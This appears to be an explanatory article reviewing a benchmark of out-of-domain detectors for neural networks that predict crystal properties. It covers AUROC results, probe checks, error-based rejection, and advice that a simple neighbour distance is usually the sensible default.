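A normalising flow is a neural network that estimates a density by reshaping the data into a bell curve. MDS-BIC measures Mahalanobis distance under a Gaussian mixture and uses the Bayesian information criterion to choose the number of components, from 1 to 128. The kernel density estimate used Scott's rule to set its bandwidth, and the one-class SVM used a nu of 0.1. The other six detectors averaged between 0.497 and 0.516.

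The best detector ranked an out-of-domain crystal as more unusual than an in-domain one in only 53 of 100 pairs, where guessing would give 50. The ranking of the detectors is therefore mostly a ranking of methods that failed, but it gives no reason to prefer the more elaborate ones. The kernel density estimate and the mixture scored within 0.006 of the distance to 20 neighbours.

Cosine similarity leads because it uses a single neighbour. It compares the directions of two feature vectors and ignores their lengths. The two neighbour distances in the table also scale every vector to length 1 first, so the neighbour with the highest cosine similarity is also the nearest one. The mean AUROC was 0.531 with one neighbour, 0.512 with 20 and 0.508 with 50, so averaging over more neighbours made detection slightly worse.

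### Could any detector have done better?

Yu and colleagues checked whether the features held any useful information by training ordinary classifiers, which they call probes, on labelled examples of in-domain and out-of-domain crystals. They tested the probes on crystals left out of training. A user who draws a trusted region has no such labels, so a probe shows roughly what a detector could achieve if the differences between the two groups were fully known in advance.

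| Property | Mean AUROC, linear probe | Mean AUROC, cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Refractive index | 0.599 | 0.569 |
| Shear modulus | 0.600 | 0.560 |
| Bulk modulus | 0.494 | 0.505 |
| Perovskite formation energy | 0.500 | 0.502 |
| Vibration frequency | 0.499 | 0.506 |

For the last three properties, the linear probe did no better than guessing, and neither did a small neural network used as a probe. Yu and colleagues conclude that the networks had discarded the information. They suggest that bulk modulus, for example, depends mainly on density and average bond stiffness, so a network can predict it without encoding which elements a crystal contains. Lysogorskiy and colleagues had similar trouble with the last hidden layer of their network, and features from an earlier layer worked better.

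For refractive index and shear modulus, results varied widely around the averages. The probe was significantly better than guessing in only 16 of 56 settings for refractive index and 16 of 60 for shear modulus, but its AUROC was close to 1 in some of these. If cosine similarity's whole advantage over guessing came from the same settings, its AUROC would have averaged about 0.73 in them. This rough calculation suggests that a simple neighbour check worked moderately well in the settings where the probe beat guessing.

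The mean AUROC also depends on the rules for dividing the crystals, and a rule can class crystals as out-of-domain even when they are not unfamiliar. In 111 of the 264 settings, the networks' errors were no larger out-of-domain than in-domain. A detector that rejected the out-of-domain crystals in those settings would have discarded good predictions. Yu and colleagues found that highly symmetric crystals were sometimes closer to the average in-domain crystal than a random in-domain sample was.

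Some of the published prediction errors are hard to reconcile with the rules. The cubic and high-symmetry rules have the same definition, so they should select the same crystals. Yet for shear modulus, one network's error rose from 0.068 in-domain to 0.119 out-of-domain under the cubic rule and fell from 0.083 to 0.081 under the high-symmetry rule. For perovskites, the oxide and nitride rules should select different crystals but give identical errors for two of the four networks. Holding out halides (compounds of fluorine, chlorine, bromine or iodine) made the errors for shear modulus at least three times larger, but for bulk modulus all four networks did slightly better on the halides than on in-domain crystals. One possible explanation is that some splits did not separate the crystals as intended. If so, 0.5 is the correct AUROC for those settings, and the overall averages understate every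 detector's performance.

A separate check supports the pessimistic reading, though. The researchers tested Mahalanobis and neighbour distances on three kinds of data split from earlier work, for refractive index and shear modulus, and no mean AUROC exceeded 0.547. In one of these tests, the error for refractive index rose from 0.463 to 0.685, yet the two detectors' mean AUROCs were only 0.502 and 0.509.

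### Finding bad predictions instead of foreign crystals

Most users care more about whether rejecting a crystal lowers the error than about which group it belongs to. Yu and colleagues tested this too, in 257 settings with one random start. They rejected the strangest crystals first and scored the error on the rest on a scale where 0 matches rejecting crystals at random and 1 matches rejecting the worst predictions first.

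| Detector | Mean score | Settings better than random |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to 10 neighbours | 0.36 | 93% |
| Isolation forest | 0.35 | 99% |
| LOF | 0.35 | 99% |
| Gaussian mixture (MDS-BIC) | 0.34 | 94% |
| One-class SVM | 0.32 | 99.6% |
| Normalising flow | 0.29 | 86% |

The detectors that could not tell the groups apart still removed bad predictions more often than chance would. This is possible because a crystal can be unusual within its own group, and the networks tended to do worse on such crystals. The methods also performed similarly. The isolation forest, which did no better than guessing in the first test, did about as well here as the neighbour distance, so the AUROC table alone is a poor basis for rejecting it.

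All of these tests used features that a network had learned for another purpose, with mostly standard settings. The researchers did not test ordinary descriptors such as composition statistics, but they name this as a natural next step. The benchmark also has no molecules, and its rules are only a stand-in for the queries that users of a real screening model would submit. The results are strong evidence against attaching a detector to a network's last layer and assuming that it works, but much weaker evidence about a density estimate on 25 descriptors that a chemist chose with the property in mind.

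### When a neighbour distance is enough

For most users, the average distance to about five training points is a sensible default. It needs no bandwidth or fitting, and it handles gaps and separate groups in the training data. None of the tests above shows a density estimate or one-class classifier reliably beating it at the same coverage. In earlier tests, Fechner and colleagues found almost no difference between a one-class SVM and a plain average of similarities, and Lenz and colleagues found that a neighbour method matched a carefully tuned SVM and was much faster to tune.

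The user still has to standardise the features, choose which to include and set the cut-off on held-out data. Mistakes in these steps can easily matter more than the choice of method, as the bioconcentration test suggests. Distances also become more alike as features are added, and a kernel density estimate has the same problem because it uses the same distances.

A kernel density estimate is worth using when the user has only a few features and plenty of data. It averages over many points, so its boundary is smoother than that of a neighbour check with a small *k*, and it can accept a small family that a larger *k* would reject. If families differ greatly in spread, a method that adjusts to local spacing, such as the LOF, is a better choice than a plain distance or a density estimate with a single bandwidth.

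The main reasons to use the other methods are the practical advantages described earlier. A Gaussian mixture suits a company that wants to keep its compounds private, and a one-class SVM suits optimisation that requires a formula for the boundary. An isolation forest, with a range check added, suits very large tables of unscaled features. These advantages hold even if the method ranks queries no better than a neighbour distance does.

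Users can test in an afternoon whether a more elaborate method does better on their own data by plotting Kaneko's curve for both methods on clusters left out of training, then repeating this with different clusters left out. Unless the elaborate method's curve is lower nearly every time over the range of coverage they intend to use, the neighbour distance is the better choice because it has fewer settings to get wrong.
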